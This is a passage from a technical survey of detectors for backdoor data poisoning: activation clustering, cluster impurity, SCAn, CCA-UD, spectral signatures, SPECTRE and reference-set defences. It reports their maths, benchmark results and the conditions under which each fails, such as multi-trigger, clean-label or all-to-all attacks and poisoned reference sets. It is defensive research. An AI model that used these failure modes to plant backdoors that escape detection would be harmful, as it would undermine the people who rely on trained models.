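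In the film-review experiment, Chen and colleagues added the invented signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelled them negative. These poisoned reviews were about a tenth of the negative class. K-means split the class into clusters of 4,798 and 479 reviews, which separated the poisoned reviews from the clean ones without error.

A defender can't check such a result by looking at a mosaic of images, so Chen and colleagues used a topic model, which lists words that tend to occur together. For the larger cluster, it listed words such as "bad", "dull" and "enough". For the smaller one, it listed the signature along with "good" and "fun", which are unexpected in negative reviews. One review in this cluster called its film the "best indie of the year".

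A made-up word that appears only in poisoned reviews is among the easiest triggers for a network to learn. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* notes that the method's effectiveness often depends on an explicit trigger like this one.

### Cluster impurity

Later methods replace k-means, the test for poison, or both. *A Benchmark Study of Backdoor Poisoning for DNN Classifiers* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2019) replaces both with a method called cluster impurity. It doesn't assume that a class has two groups, and it doesn't use cluster size to decide which group is poison.

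The method keeps every activation in the last hidden layer and fits a Gaussian mixture to each class. This model treats the class as a sum of several bell-shaped clouds, each with its own centre, shape and size. To choose the number of clouds, the method minimises the Bayesian information criterion:

$$\text{BIC} = m \ln n - 2 \ln L$$

Here $L$ is the likelihood of the data under the model, $m$ is the number of free parameters in the model, and $n$ is the number of samples. Adding a cloud always improves the fit, but the first term penalises the extra parameters.

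The method then blurs every image slightly, by averaging each 2 × 2 block of pixels, and classifies it again. Blurring should leave a clean bird recognisable, but it can destroy a small trigger, and the network then assigns the image its true class. A cluster's impurity is the share of its images whose classification changes. The defender removes every cluster whose impurity exceeds a threshold, which *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* sets at 10%.

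Xiang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 photographs of planes that were labelled "bird" and had a single pixel slightly brightened as the trigger. In one test, the mixture models found 18 clusters in the ten classes, although only one class contained poison. Only one of the 18 clusters had high impurity. K-means would have split several of these classes into the wrong number of groups.

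Across six trigger strengths, cluster impurity detected 96.2% to 98.9% of the poisoned images and flagged at most 0.4% of the clean ones. Activation clustering detected 62.2% to 85.1% of the poisoned images, even though Xiang and colleagues specified which class was poisoned and which cluster contained more of the poison. It also discarded 34% to 57% of the clean bird images.

Detection depends heavily on the number of activations. In 2020, Xiang and colleagues tested 18 attacks on a wide and a narrow version of the same architecture. On the wide version, the criterion selected a single cluster for every poisoned class, so cluster impurity detected no poisoned images. On the narrow version, cluster impurity detected at least 89% of the poisoned images in 16 of the attacks, but in three of those it also removed about half of the clean images in the target class.

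The penalty term explains the difference. A cloud in $d$ dimensions has $d$ values for its centre and $d(d+1)/2$ for its shape. That is about 132,000 values for the wide network's 512 activations and about 2,100 for the narrow network's 64. For a class of 5,500 images, a second cloud therefore has to improve $2 \ln L$ by about 206 per image in the wide network, but only 3.4 in the narrow one. Activation clustering, which first reduces the dimension of the vectors, did better on the wide network than on the narrow one.

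The method also depends on blurring to remove the trigger. Guo and colleagues got an average AUROC of 0.964 with a small patch on handwritten digits, but only 0.178 with a gradual change in brightness across the image, which blurring doesn't remove. The average was 0.488 for a clean-label attack, where removing the trigger doesn't change the classification because the label was already correct.

### SCAn

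SCAn keeps the idea of two groups but changes how it measures distance. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, start from the observation that many differences between images have nothing to do with their class. In face recognition, different people smile, turn their heads and stand in different light in much the same ways. SCAn therefore describes each activation vector as the sum of a class part and a variation part:

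$$a = \mu_t + e$$

The class part $\mu_t$ is the same for every sample in class $t$. The variation part $e$ differs from sample to sample, but SCAn assumes it follows the same distribution in every class. A poisoned class doesn't fit this description, because its clean and poisoned samples have different class parts, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$.

SCAn works as follows:

1. Estimate the covariance $S$ of the variation part from a verified set of clean samples.
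2. Divide a class into two random groups and estimate the centre of each.
3. Move every sample to the group with the nearer centre, measuring distance relative to the ordinary variation described by $S$. Recompute the centres and repeat until the groups stop changing.
4. Measure how much better two centres fit the class than one does.
5. Flag the class if this improvement is far larger than in other classes.

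If the centres are the averages of their groups, and the smaller group holds a share $\varepsilon$ of the class, the improvement in fit is

$$J_t = n\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,(\mu_1 - \mu_2)^\top S^{-1} (\mu_1 - \mu_2)$$

This is the quantity that k-means maximises, except for the factor $S^{-1}$, which gives less weight to directions in which clean samples vary a lot. Suppose differences in lighting spread the activations with a standard deviation of 10 in one direction, and a trigger shifts a tenth of the class by 5 in another direction, where the standard deviation is only 1. Splitting the class in half by lighting reduces the average squared distance to the cluster mean by about 64, while separating the poison reduces it by 2.25, so k-means splits by lighting. SCAn in effect divides each direction by its standard deviation, which lowers the first reduction to about 0.64 and leaves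 the second at 2.25, so it separates the poison.

Two centres always fit a class at least as well as one, so clean classes also have positive values of $J_t$. SCAn compares each class with the median and flags it if

$$\frac{|J_t - \text{median}(J)|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}(J)} > \exp(2) \approx 7.39$$

where MAD is the median absolute deviation. The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation.

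Tang and colleagues designed SCAn for backdoors that work for only one source class. To plant one, the attacker also adds the trigger to images from other classes and leaves their labels correct. The network then has to use both the trigger and the source class, and the poisoned activations move closer to the clean ones. The researchers trained 1,376 networks with such backdoors on traffic signs and set both activation clustering and SCAn to catch 95% of the poisoned classes. Activation clustering wrongly flagged 77.5% of the clean classes, and SCAn 0.15%. Against ordinary backdoors, neither method flagged any clean classes.

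SCAn worked in one test with a verified set of 0.3% of the dataset, and it still worked when up to 17% of the images in this set were poisoned. A more serious weakness is that it relies on comparing classes, and an attacker can poison many of them. With 1% of the data verified, SCAn began to miss classes when the attacker used eight triggers with eight different target classes. Yuan and colleagues found that it detects nothing in all-to-all attacks.

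### CCA-UD

Guo and colleagues designed CCA-UD to detect poisoned samples whatever fraction of a class they make up. It reduces each class's activations to two dimensions with UMAP, then clusters them with DBSCAN, one of the algorithms Chen and colleagues had passed over in favour of k-means.

DBSCAN groups samples that lie in dense regions. A sample is a core point if at least 20 samples, counting itself, lie within a distance of 0.8 from it. Core points within this distance of each other belong to the same cluster, along with any other samples within the same distance of them. DBSCAN determines the number of clusters from the data, and a small dense group can form its own cluster alongside a much larger one. CCA-UD immediately flags the few samples that belong to no cluster.

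To test a cluster, CCA-UD goes back to the full activation vectors. It subtracts the average of some verified clean samples of the class from the average of the cluster:

$$\beta = \bar{a}_{\text{cluster}} - \bar{a}_{\text{clean}}$$

$\beta$ should be small if the cluster is clean, but should contain the network's response to the trigger if the cluster is poisoned. CCA-UD adds $\beta$ to the activations of verified samples from all other classes, replaces negative values with zero and runs the result through the rest of the network to classify it. It flags the cluster if a large enough share of these samples are now assigned the cluster's label.

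For example, in a clean-label attack on the toy network from the start of this report, an ordinary speed-limit sign has activations (0, 0.3) and one with a sticker has (0, 2.3), so $\beta$ is (0, 2). Adding this to a stop sign's (1.6, 0) gives (1.6, 2). The "stop" score is then −0.4 and the "speed limit" score is 6, so the network's answer changes to "speed limit". A clean cluster with an average of (0, 0.4) gives a $\beta$ of (0, 0.1), and the answer stays "stop".

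With relabelled poison, a stickered stop sign has activations (1.6, 0.8), so $\beta$ is (1.6, 0.5) and includes the features of a stop sign as well as the sticker. Adding $\beta$ to the activations of an ordinary stop sign doesn't change the toy network's prediction. Guo and colleagues expect the trigger to determine the prediction in a trained network, which has learned to let it override the source class.

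Their results support this. The table shows the AUROC of four methods on handwritten digits with a small patch and false labels.

| Poisoned share of the class | Activation clustering | Cluster impurity | SCAn | CCA-UD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.563 | 0.876 | 0.810 | 0.949 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.977 | 0.987 | 0.994 |
| 9.6% | 0.757 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.999 |
| 18.6% | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
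| 35.9% | 0.998 | 0.964 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| 55% | 0.001 | 0.953 | 0.001 | 1.000 |

SCAn fails when 55% of a class's samples are poisoned, for the same reason as activation clustering. Guo and colleagues had it flag the smaller group, which in this case is the clean one. Cluster impurity and CCA-UD test how a cluster affects the network's predictions, so they can flag a cluster even when it contains most of the class.

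CCA-UD did about as well with other triggers. Across three attacks on CIFAR-10, including one that warps the whole image, it found an average of 99.6% of the poisoned images, compared with 77.5% for SCAn, and flagged 0.2% of the clean images in the target class. Guo and colleagues also report similar results whichever layer they recorded, which they attribute to UMAP. If this holds more widely, CCA-UD would be less sensitive to the choice of layer than Jebreel and colleagues found activation clustering to be.

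The AUROC figures on digits don't show what share of the flagged images are actually poisoned. Guo and colleagues set CCA-UD's threshold to flag about 5% of clean samples. With 2.5% of one class poisoned, it found 90.8% of the poisoned images, or about 140. It would also have flagged about 3,000 of the 60,000 clean digits, so fewer than one in twenty flagged images would have been poisoned.

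## Scoring samples along directions of variance

Clustering methods divide a class into groups and evaluate each group as a whole. In 2018, Tran and colleagues introduced spectral signatures, a method that instead scores each sample by how far it lies from the class average in one direction. The method is still used, including on networks that process source code, as in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025).

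### Spectral signatures

As in activation clustering, the defender groups late-layer activations by label. For each class, the defender then:

1. subtracts the class average from every vector;
2. finds the direction in which the centred vectors vary most;
3. scores each sample by its squared position along that direction;
4. removes the samples with the highest scores.

If $a_i$ is the activation vector of sample $i$, $\bar{a}$ is the class average and $v$ is a vector of length 1 in the chosen direction, the score is

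$$\tau_i = \left( (a_i - \bar{a}) \cdot v \right)^2$$

The direction $v$ is the first principal component. Tran and colleagues compute it with a singular value decomposition and call it the top singular vector.

The method works because poisoned samples add variance along the line between the clean and poisoned groups. When the added variance is large enough, this line becomes the direction of greatest variance, and the poisoned samples lie far out along it.

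Checking each activation separately could miss the same shift. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that estimators that treat coordinates one by one miss directions that aren't aligned with any single coordinate. Suppose each activation has a standard deviation of 1 and a trigger shifts the vector by a distance of 6, spread evenly over 100 activations. Each activation then changes by only 0.6, well within its ordinary variation.

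The defender must supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned samples. The algorithm removes 1.5 times that number from every class, because it doesn't identify which class the attacker targeted. With a limit of 500 on CIFAR-10, it removes 750 images from each of the ten classes, so at least 7,000 of the 7,500 removed images are clean.

### How far apart the groups must be

Tran and colleagues prove a condition under which the score separates the two groups. Let $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ be the average activation vectors of the clean and poisoned samples, and let $\sigma^2$ be an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. The share of poison $\varepsilon$ must be below one half. The groups are separable if

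$$\lVert \mu_D - \mu_W \rVert^2 \geq \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

For $\sigma = 1$, this gives:

| Poisoned share of the class | Distance between the averages |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7.7 |
| 5% | 11.0 |
| 1% | 24.5 |

The proof first shows that at such a distance the poison contributes so much variance that $v$ must point roughly from one average to the other. It then uses Chebyshev's inequality to limit how many samples can lie far from their group's average. Whatever the shape of the group, at most a share $\sigma^2/t^2$ of its samples can be further than $t$ from the average in a given direction. For example, with $\sigma = 1$ and $t = 3.16$, the limit is about 10%.

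"Separable" has a fairly weak meaning here. It requires a threshold such that less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the clean samples score above it and less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned samples score below it. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a class of 900 clean and 100 poisoned samples, the threshold would catch at least 90 poisoned samples, but it could also catch almost 90 clean ones.

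The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Chebyshev's inequality allows for the worst possible distribution, and real activations may have far fewer extreme values. Suppose both groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and 10% of the class is poisoned. A distance of 5 is then enough to put fewer than 3% of each group on the wrong side of a threshold, if there are enough samples to find the right direction.

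The proof also assumes that the defender knows the exact averages and variances. For real samples, Tran and colleagues replace the 6 with a 10 and require on the order of $d \log n / \varepsilon$ samples, where $d$ is the number of activations and $n$ the number of samples. With 4,096 activations and 10% poison, this is about 350,000 samples times an unspecified constant. Each CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 images, so the theorem explains why the method can work there but doesn't guarantee that it will.

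### Results on CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues tested each of 18 backdoors twice, with 250 and with 500 poisoned images added to a class of 5,000. With 500, the method left at most 7 poisoned images in the data. With 250, it left none in nine of the tests and 57 in the worst one. After retraining, the attack succeeded at most 1.5 percentage points more often than it did on a network trained on clean data. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 92% and 93%, even though the method also removed many clean images.

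For two of the attacks, the paper gives the three largest singular values of the class. A singular value measures the total spread of the samples in one direction.

| Class | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 1,194 | 1,116 | 968 |
| Birds and poisoned planes | 1,613 | 1,207 | 1,130 |
| Cats | 1,017 | 892 | 878 |
| Cats and poisoned cars | 1,884 | 1,031 | 914 |

The poison raised the first value for birds from 1,194 to 1,613. The next two values, 1,207 and 1,130, are close to the first two for clean birds. One would expect this if the poison added a new direction of variance and moved the existing ones down a place.

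These figures also show that detection can work even when the theorem's condition isn't met. Adding the poisoned planes moved the average of the bird class by 6.19. If there were 500 of them, as in the paper's plots, their average was about 68 from that of the clean birds. If the singular values are those of the matrix of centred activations, the clean birds' standard deviation in their direction of greatest variance was about 16.9. The condition would then require a distance of at least 137, about twice the actual one.

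A natural subgroup could also create variance. A conference reviewer of Tran and colleagues' paper objected that a class such as "mammals" contains bears, dogs and cats, which the method might mistake for poison. The published paper includes a test on a class called "pets", which combines cats and dogs. The method removed every poisoned car from this class in all eight runs. The reviewer still wanted tests on classes with more distinct subgroups and against attackers who try to avoid detection.

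Spectral signatures performed less well in later tests by other researchers. *PiDAn* (2022) reports that the method removed fewer than half of the poisoned samples from a large set of photographs and fewer than 30% from a set of traffic signs, so the backdoors survived retraining.

### Classes that are mostly poison

Tamang found that the score worked less well as the poisoning rate rose, which is surprising because more poison creates more variance. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC fell from 0.934 with 1% of the dataset poisoned to 0.811 at 5% and 0.545 at 10%. Tamang had no explanation for the result at 10%.

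Part of the decline comes from how Tamang combined the classes. To make scores comparable across classes, Tamang replaced each score with its percentile rank within its class, so every clean class also had images ranked near the top. If 28% of a class is poisoned, a perfect detector gives those images the top 28% of the ranks, which average 0.86. It therefore ranks a poisoned image above a random image from another class only 86% of the time. The class sizes can be used to correct for this and calculate the AUROC within the target class alone.

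| Dataset | Poisoned share of the target class | Reported AUROC | AUROC within the target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 4% | 0.986 | 1.00 |
| Chest X-rays | 16% | 0.940 | 1.00 |
| Chest X-rays | 28% | 0.894 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9% | 0.934 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | 33% | 0.811 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0.545 | 0.58 |

After this correction, the method did well in every test except the one where half the class was poisoned. The formula for the score suggests why. The class average lies between the clean and poisoned groups, closer to the larger one. When 9% of the class is poisoned, the poisoned group is ten times as far from the average as the clean group. At 33%, it is twice as far, and at 50% the two groups are equally far from it, on opposite sides. Squaring the position removes the sign, so both groups then get similar scores even if they are far apart. This is also why the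 theorem requires the poisoned share to be below one half.

### Why the widest direction can be the wrong one

A more common problem is that clean samples may vary so much in some other direction that the method never scores samples along the one that separates poisoned samples from clean ones.

Suppose each sample in a class has only two activations. Among clean samples, the first has a variance of 25 and the second a variance of 1. The attacker poisons 10% of the class, and the trigger raises the second activation by 6, which is six standard deviations. A defender who looked at the second activation could easily tell the poisoned samples from the clean ones.

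A shift of $\Delta$ adds $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta^2$ to the variance, so the variance of the second activation rises to

$$1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 \times 6^2 = 4.24$$

This is still far below 25, so spectral signatures scores the samples along the first axis, where the trigger has no effect. A clean sample at (8, 0.5) scores 64, and a poisoned sample at (1, 6) scores 1. The method would use the second axis only if the trigger shifted the second activation by more than 16.3, or by more than 49 if only 1% of the class were poisoned.

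The solution is to whiten the activations so that clean samples vary equally in all directions, as SCAn in effect does. In this example, the defender divides the first activation by 5 and leaves the second unchanged.

| | Variance, first axis | Variance, second axis | Direction chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before whitening | 25 | 4.24 | First |
| After whitening | 1 | 4.24 | Second |

The clean sample now scores 0.01 and the poisoned one 29.

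The defender has to rescale using the variance of the clean samples only. If the defender whitens with the variance of the whole class, the second activation's variance also becomes 1, so no direction stands out and the defender can only use a sample's overall distance from the centre.

### Estimating the clean variance

A defender with enough verified clean samples can estimate their variance directly. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) does this with trusted data. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, assume that the defender has no such samples and estimate the clean variance from the poisoned class using robust statistics.

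Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019) explain in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* that a small group of samples can't move the average far without also adding a lot of variance. In the two-activation example, the poison moves the average of the second activation by only 0.6 but adds 3.24 to its variance. A filter can therefore look for a direction in which the variance is too high, discard the samples furthest out in that direction and repeat until no such direction remains. It will discard some clean samples too, but on average it removes more poison than clean data because the poison causes most of the excess variance.

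This requires knowing how much variance is too much, which is hard when the clean variance is unknown. The estimator that Hayase and colleagues use avoids this problem by assuming that clean activations follow a bell curve. For a bell curve, the average fourth power of the distance from the mean is 3 times the square of the variance. On the second axis of the example, it is 6 times the square, because a few samples lie very far from the mean. The estimator searches all directions and combinations of directions for such discrepancies and removes the samples that cause them.

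The filter is used only to estimate the clean average and variance. SPECTRE afterwards scores every sample, including those that the filter discarded.

### The SPECTRE procedure

SPECTRE takes the activation vectors of one class and:

1. reduces them to the $k$ directions with the most variance;
2. estimates the average $\hat{\mu}$ and covariance $\hat{\Sigma}$ of the clean samples with the robust estimator;
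3. whitens every sample, $\tilde{h}_i = \hat{\Sigma}^{-1/2}(h_i - \hat{\mu})$;
4. gives each sample a quantum entropy score;
5. removes the samples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the defender expects to be poisoned.

Hayase and colleagues tested how much the whitening contributes. The table shows how many poisoned images SPECTRE removed without whitening, with whitening based on the ordinary covariance of the whole class, and with whitening based on the robust estimate. The periodic attack adds a faint wave pattern to the whole image.

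| Attack | Poisoned images | No whitening | Ordinary covariance | Robust covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 250 | 131 | 203 | 249 |
| One pixel | 125 | 0 | 51 | 124 |
| Periodic | 250 | 2 | 105 | 248 |
| Clean-label, distorted images | 125 | 1 | 125 | 125 |

Ordinary whitening was enough for the clean-label attack. The robust estimate made a large difference for the other attacks, which is consistent with the two-activation example.

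### The quantum entropy score

After whitening, clean samples should have a variance of about 1 in every direction, and any direction with a larger variance probably contains poison. The defender could score samples along the direction with the largest variance, as Tran and colleagues do. But if the attacker uses several triggers, the poison may spread over several directions. The defender could instead use a sample's distance from the centre, but this gives the many directions without poison as much weight as those with it.

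The quantum entropy score, which Dong and colleagues introduced, is a compromise between the two. Let $x_{ij}$ be the position of sample $i$ along the $j$-th direction of the whitened data, and let $\lambda_j$ be the variance in that direction, with $\lambda_1$ the largest. The version in SPECTRE is equivalent to

$$\tau_i = \frac{\sum_j w_j x_{ij}^2}{\sum_j w_j}, \qquad w_j = \exp\left( \alpha \, \frac{\lambda_j - 1}{\lambda_1 - 1} \right)$$

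The parameter $\alpha$ controls how much extra weight the score gives to directions with excess variance. When $\alpha$ is 0, every direction has the same weight, so the score depends only on the distance from the centre. When $\alpha$ is infinite, only the direction with the most variance counts. At $\alpha = 4$, that direction has about 55 times the weight of a direction with a variance of 1. If one of 60 directions has excess variance and the rest have a variance of 1, that one direction gets 48% of the weight, compared with 1.7% at $\alpha = 0$.

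The weights solve an optimisation problem that rewards both putting weight on directions with high variance and spreading the weight widely. The problem measures spread by quantum entropy, the term from physics that gives the method its name.

Hayase and colleagues compared different values of $\alpha$ on pixel attacks. In the attacks with two or three pixels, the attacker divides the poisoned images into two or three groups and adds a different pixel to the images in each group. At test time, all the pixels appear together, which strengthens the trigger. The table shows how many poisoned images the method missed.

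| Attack | Poisoned images | Missed, α = 0 | Missed, α = 4 | Missed, α = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 3 | 0 | 118 |
| Two pixels | 250 | 69 | 30 | 97 |
| Three pixels | 62 | 22 | 5 | 5 |

In the first attack, the poisoned images varied so much among themselves that the direction of greatest variance was about 36° away from the line between the clean and poisoned averages. Scoring along that direction alone therefore missed 118 images. Distance from the centre worked well because the poisoned images were far from it in many directions. In the attack with only 62 poisoned images, they stood out in just one direction, and averaging it with all the others hid the difference.

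None of the other values the paper compared, including 2 and 8, missed fewer images than $\alpha = 4$ in any of the three attacks. Dong and colleagues had already recommended 4 after testing the score on artificial data, word vectors and images with dead pixels, so the value wasn't tuned to these attacks. The paper's full results list 13 missed images for the two-pixel attack, not 30, so the exact numbers may vary between runs.

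### Choosing the number of dimensions

SPECTRE must first reduce the number of dimensions because its robust estimator needs a very large number of samples when there are many dimensions. In Hayase and colleagues' experiments, each image had 4,096 activations, whose covariance contains about 8.4 million distinct entries, but each class had only about 5,000 images. In theory, the estimator needs on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ samples, where $d$ is the number of activations and $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of samples that are poisoned. With 10% poison, that is more than a billion samples.

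Even without poison, the estimate would be poor. If all 4,096 directions had a true variance of 1, the variances measured from 5,000 samples would range from about 0.01 to 3.6 by chance. Whitening would then stretch the directions with the lowest measured variance about tenfold. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) describes the same effect in classifiers trained on activations. When the number of dimensions approaches the number of samples, whitening amplifies noise, and the classifier can start to rely on that noise.

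If $k$ is too small, the reduction discards the poison's direction before whitening can make it stand out. The robust estimate fails if $k$ is so large that it includes directions in which clean activations aren't normally distributed.

No single number of dimensions works for every attack. With 500 poisoned images in a clean-label attack, SPECTRE had to use 55 dimensions or fewer, and could fail completely with 60. With 31 poisoned images in a two-pixel attack, it needed at least 85.

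Hayase and colleagues therefore choose $k$ separately for each dataset. For each value up to a maximum, they run SPECTRE and remove the suspicious samples. They then whiten the whole class, including the removed samples, using the covariance of the samples that remain. If SPECTRE removed the poisoned samples, they don't affect this covariance, so they lie far out after whitening and the average score is high. Hayase and colleagues keep the $k$ with the highest average score.

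| Choice of dimensions | Average share of poison removed | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 76.5% | 0% |
| Always 100 | 86.8% | 4.0% |
| Highest average score | 98.2% | 87.1% |
| Best possible for each attack | 98.6% | 90.3% |

To identify the target class, the procedure runs on every class and picks the one with the highest value of the same average score. This choice was correct for every attack with a success rate above 33%. Because the procedure always picks exactly one class, it can't be used to tell whether a dataset is clean, and it would miss most of the poison in an all-to-all attack.

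The defender also has to estimate how many samples are poisoned. SPECTRE usually ranks the poisoned samples first, so an estimate that is somewhat too high mainly leads the defender to discard some clean samples as well. Yang and colleagues supplied both the target class and the number of poisoned samples, so their results don't show how well SPECTRE works without that information.

### SPECTRE compared with spectral signatures

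Hayase and colleagues ran both methods on CIFAR-10. The pixel and periodic attacks use pictures of trucks labelled as deer, and the clean-label attack uses altered images of deer.

| Attack | Poisoned images | Attack success, no defence | Removed by spectral signatures | Removed by SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94% | 471 | 500 |
| One pixel | 250 | 89% | 103 | 249 |
| One pixel | 125 | 63% | 0 | 122 |
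| One pixel | 62 | 33% | 0 | 59 |
| Three pixels | 500 | 99% | 147 | 486 |
| Periodic | 500 | 98% | 19 | 493 |
| Clean-label, generated images | 125 | 68% | 28 | 125 |

The one-pixel attack started to work at about 64 poisoned images. Between 64 and 256, spectral signatures failed to stop it and sometimes made it stronger. With 125 poisoned images, the method removed about 187 images, all clean, and the attack success rate rose from 63% to 83% after retraining. Part of this increase may be chance, because the researchers retrained only once for each test, but removing clean deer images raises the poisoned share of the class. The success rate was zero after filtering with SPECTRE.

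With 250 poisoned images, spectral signatures removed 103 in Hayase and colleagues' test, compared with at least 193 in Tran and colleagues' original tests. Hayase and colleagues reproduced the original architecture and training, so the difference may come from the choice of classes and trigger. They also tried nine other pairs of classes with a one-pixel trigger and 500 poisoned images. Spectral signatures removed between 195 and 491 of those images, depending on the pair, and a defender can't know in advance which result to expect.

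SPECTRE removed at least 493 of the 500 poisoned images in each of those nine tests, but it was less reliable against three-pixel attacks. With 125 poisoned images, it removed at least 108 for four of the nine pairs and at most 47 for the other five. When the attacker labelled dogs as cats, SPECTRE removed one poisoned image, and the attack still succeeded 67% of the time after retraining.

Hayase and colleagues suspect that in these cases the network had merged the clean and poisoned samples before the layer they recorded. If so, an earlier layer might have worked better, as it did for the detectors that Jebreel and colleagues tested. In *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) argue more generally that methods such as SPECTRE improve the analysis of the activations but leave it to chance whether ordinary training separates poisoned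 samples from clean ones. They propose that the defender instead train the network so that it fits poisoned samples but fails to fit most clean ones.

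## Detectors that learn from verified examples

Activation clustering and SPECTRE must infer what clean data looks like from a class that may contain poisoned samples. A defender who trusts some information about the samples can check the rest of the data against it. Class labels are the easiest information to get because they come with the dataset. An expert's verdict on individual samples takes more work to get, but it can still be right when the labels are wrong.

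### Trusting the class labels

In Shafahi and colleagues' fish-and-dog attack, the altered dog images keep their correct label but lie among the fish images in activation space. Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) use this mismatch in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*. Their method finds each training image's *k* nearest neighbours in the last hidden layer and removes the image if its label isn't the most common one among those neighbours.

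As with the nearest-neighbour test on CLIP, *k* has to be large enough that a poisoned image's neighbours aren't all poisoned too. If *k* is more than twice the number of poisoned images, they can't form a majority of the neighbours. The defender doesn't know that number, but Peri and colleagues recommend a *k* between one and two times the size of the largest class. With much larger values, the neighbourhood of a clean dog image extends into other classes, and the method removes too many clean images.

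Peri and colleagues tested Deep k-NN on CIFAR-10 with 16 sets of 50 poisoned images. It removed 799 of the 800 poisoned images and 0.6% of the clean ones. In another test, they added five poisoned images at a time to a small dataset of 500. Over 102 trials, Deep k-NN removed all 510 poisoned images and 4.3% of the clean ones. A simpler method, which removes the images furthest from the average of their class, caught only 395 poisoned images in the first test but 509 in the second.

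Both tests used a feature extractor trained on clean images, which a defender may not have. The vote also needs enough fish images. The defence failed more often when the fish class was less than about 70% as large as the others. The researchers corrected this by copying fish images until the classes were equal in size.

False labels are a more serious problem. In Dey and Islam's test, a similar neighbour check using features from a network trained on changed labels did little better than chance. *Trust Under Siege* (2025) applies Deep k-NN to Android malware data in which attackers had manipulated the labels. In one setting, the defence raised a neural network's malware detection rate by 20% but lowered a tree-based model's by the same amount. Attacks meant to get a particular app misclassified succeeded more often against the neural network with the defence than without it.

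### Clean reference sets

Instead of relying on labels, many defences use a reference set of samples verified as clean. Han and colleagues list the set sizes that earlier work assumes, which range from 100 images for a detector that searches an image's frequency spectrum for triggers to 10,000 for De-Pois, which by default uses 20% of CIFAR-10. With a reference set of 0.5% of the data, De-Pois's accuracy falls from about 90% to 70%.

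Other detectors need far fewer verified examples. *ASSET* (2023) describes one that trains a network to behave differently on poisoned samples than on clean reference samples, without using class labels. In a test with the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, it found 99.5% of the poisoned images with 1,000 reference images and 98.2% with ten (one per class).

The source of the reference images can matter more than their number. With images from CIFAR-100, which resemble the suspect data, ASSET still found 98.6% of the poisoned samples. With images of traffic signs, it found none and flagged every clean image.

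Detectors that use reference samples can also fail when the defender can't train them properly. *Secure Transfer Learning* reports that ASSET and confusion training, which makes a network fit poisoned samples but not clean ones, became unreliable when the defender couldn't train the whole network.

### Poison in the reference set

An expert can make mistakes, so some reference samples may be poisoned. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) deliberately contaminated the reference sets of five defences.

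| Defence | Purpose | Bad samples in the set | Result with a clean set | Result with a contaminated set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | Find poisoned samples | 1 of 100 | 99.95% found | 3.1% found |
| MNTD | Recognise poisoned networks | 10 of 1,000 | AUROC 0.999 | AUROC 0.628 |
| I-BAU | Remove a backdoor | 8 of 1,000 | 12.6% attack success | 81.8% attack success |
| Neural Cleanse | Remove a backdoor | 30 of 1,000 | 18.8% attack success | 62.7% attack success |
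| MW-Net | Train despite false labels | 20 of 100 | 91.2% accuracy | 81.8% accuracy |

Zeng and colleagues conclude, and Han and colleagues repeat, that these defences fail when less than 1% of the set is poisoned. The table supports a weaker claim, because only I-BAU's contamination was below 1%, and MW-Net was still much more accurate than training without a defence (70.0%) when a fifth of its set was mislabelled.

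Unlike those five, SCAn and Beatrix examine the activations of the suspect samples, and both tolerate much more poison in their reference sets. SCAn still worked with up to 17% of its reference set poisoned. Ma and colleagues found that Beatrix could still identify the target class when five of the 30 reference images per class were poisoned. Beatrix compares samples with a median, which five unusual values out of 30 can't move far.

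ASSET, which trains on its reference set, is much more sensitive to poison in that set. It found 85.4% of the poisoned training samples when one of the 1,000 reference images was poisoned, but only 0.16% when ten were. This is probably because a network trained to treat the reference samples as clean also learns to treat the trigger as clean.

Clean-label attacks make it hard to keep poisoned samples out of the verified set. Zeng and colleagues recruited 48 inspectors from three data-labelling companies and gave each 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 10% of them poisoned. The inspectors missed about 8% of the poisoned images when only the labels were false, and 11% when the attacker had changed both label and picture. When the attacker had changed only the picture, as in a clean-label attack, they missed over 86%, hardly better than guessing. They also flagged 9% of the clean images.

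A small reference set is more likely than a large one to be free of poison. Suppose an attacker poisons 10% of one class in CIFAR-10 and the inspector can't recognise the poisoned images. A reference set with two images per class then contains poison 19% of the time, and one with ten per class contains it 65% of the time. With 100 per class, contamination is almost certain.

META-SIFT selects the reference set automatically. It looks for a split of the dataset in which a network trained on one part makes large errors on the other, on the theory that clean and poisoned data follow different patterns. Zeng and colleagues report that the selected sets contained no poison under a wide range of attacks.

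### Too few samples to train a classifier

An inspection careful enough to verify clean samples may also confirm that some samples are poisoned. Han and colleagues argue that these poisoned samples are more informative than the clean ones. A detector trained only on clean samples has to flag anything unusual, whereas one that also has verified poisoned samples can focus on the region of activation space where they lie.

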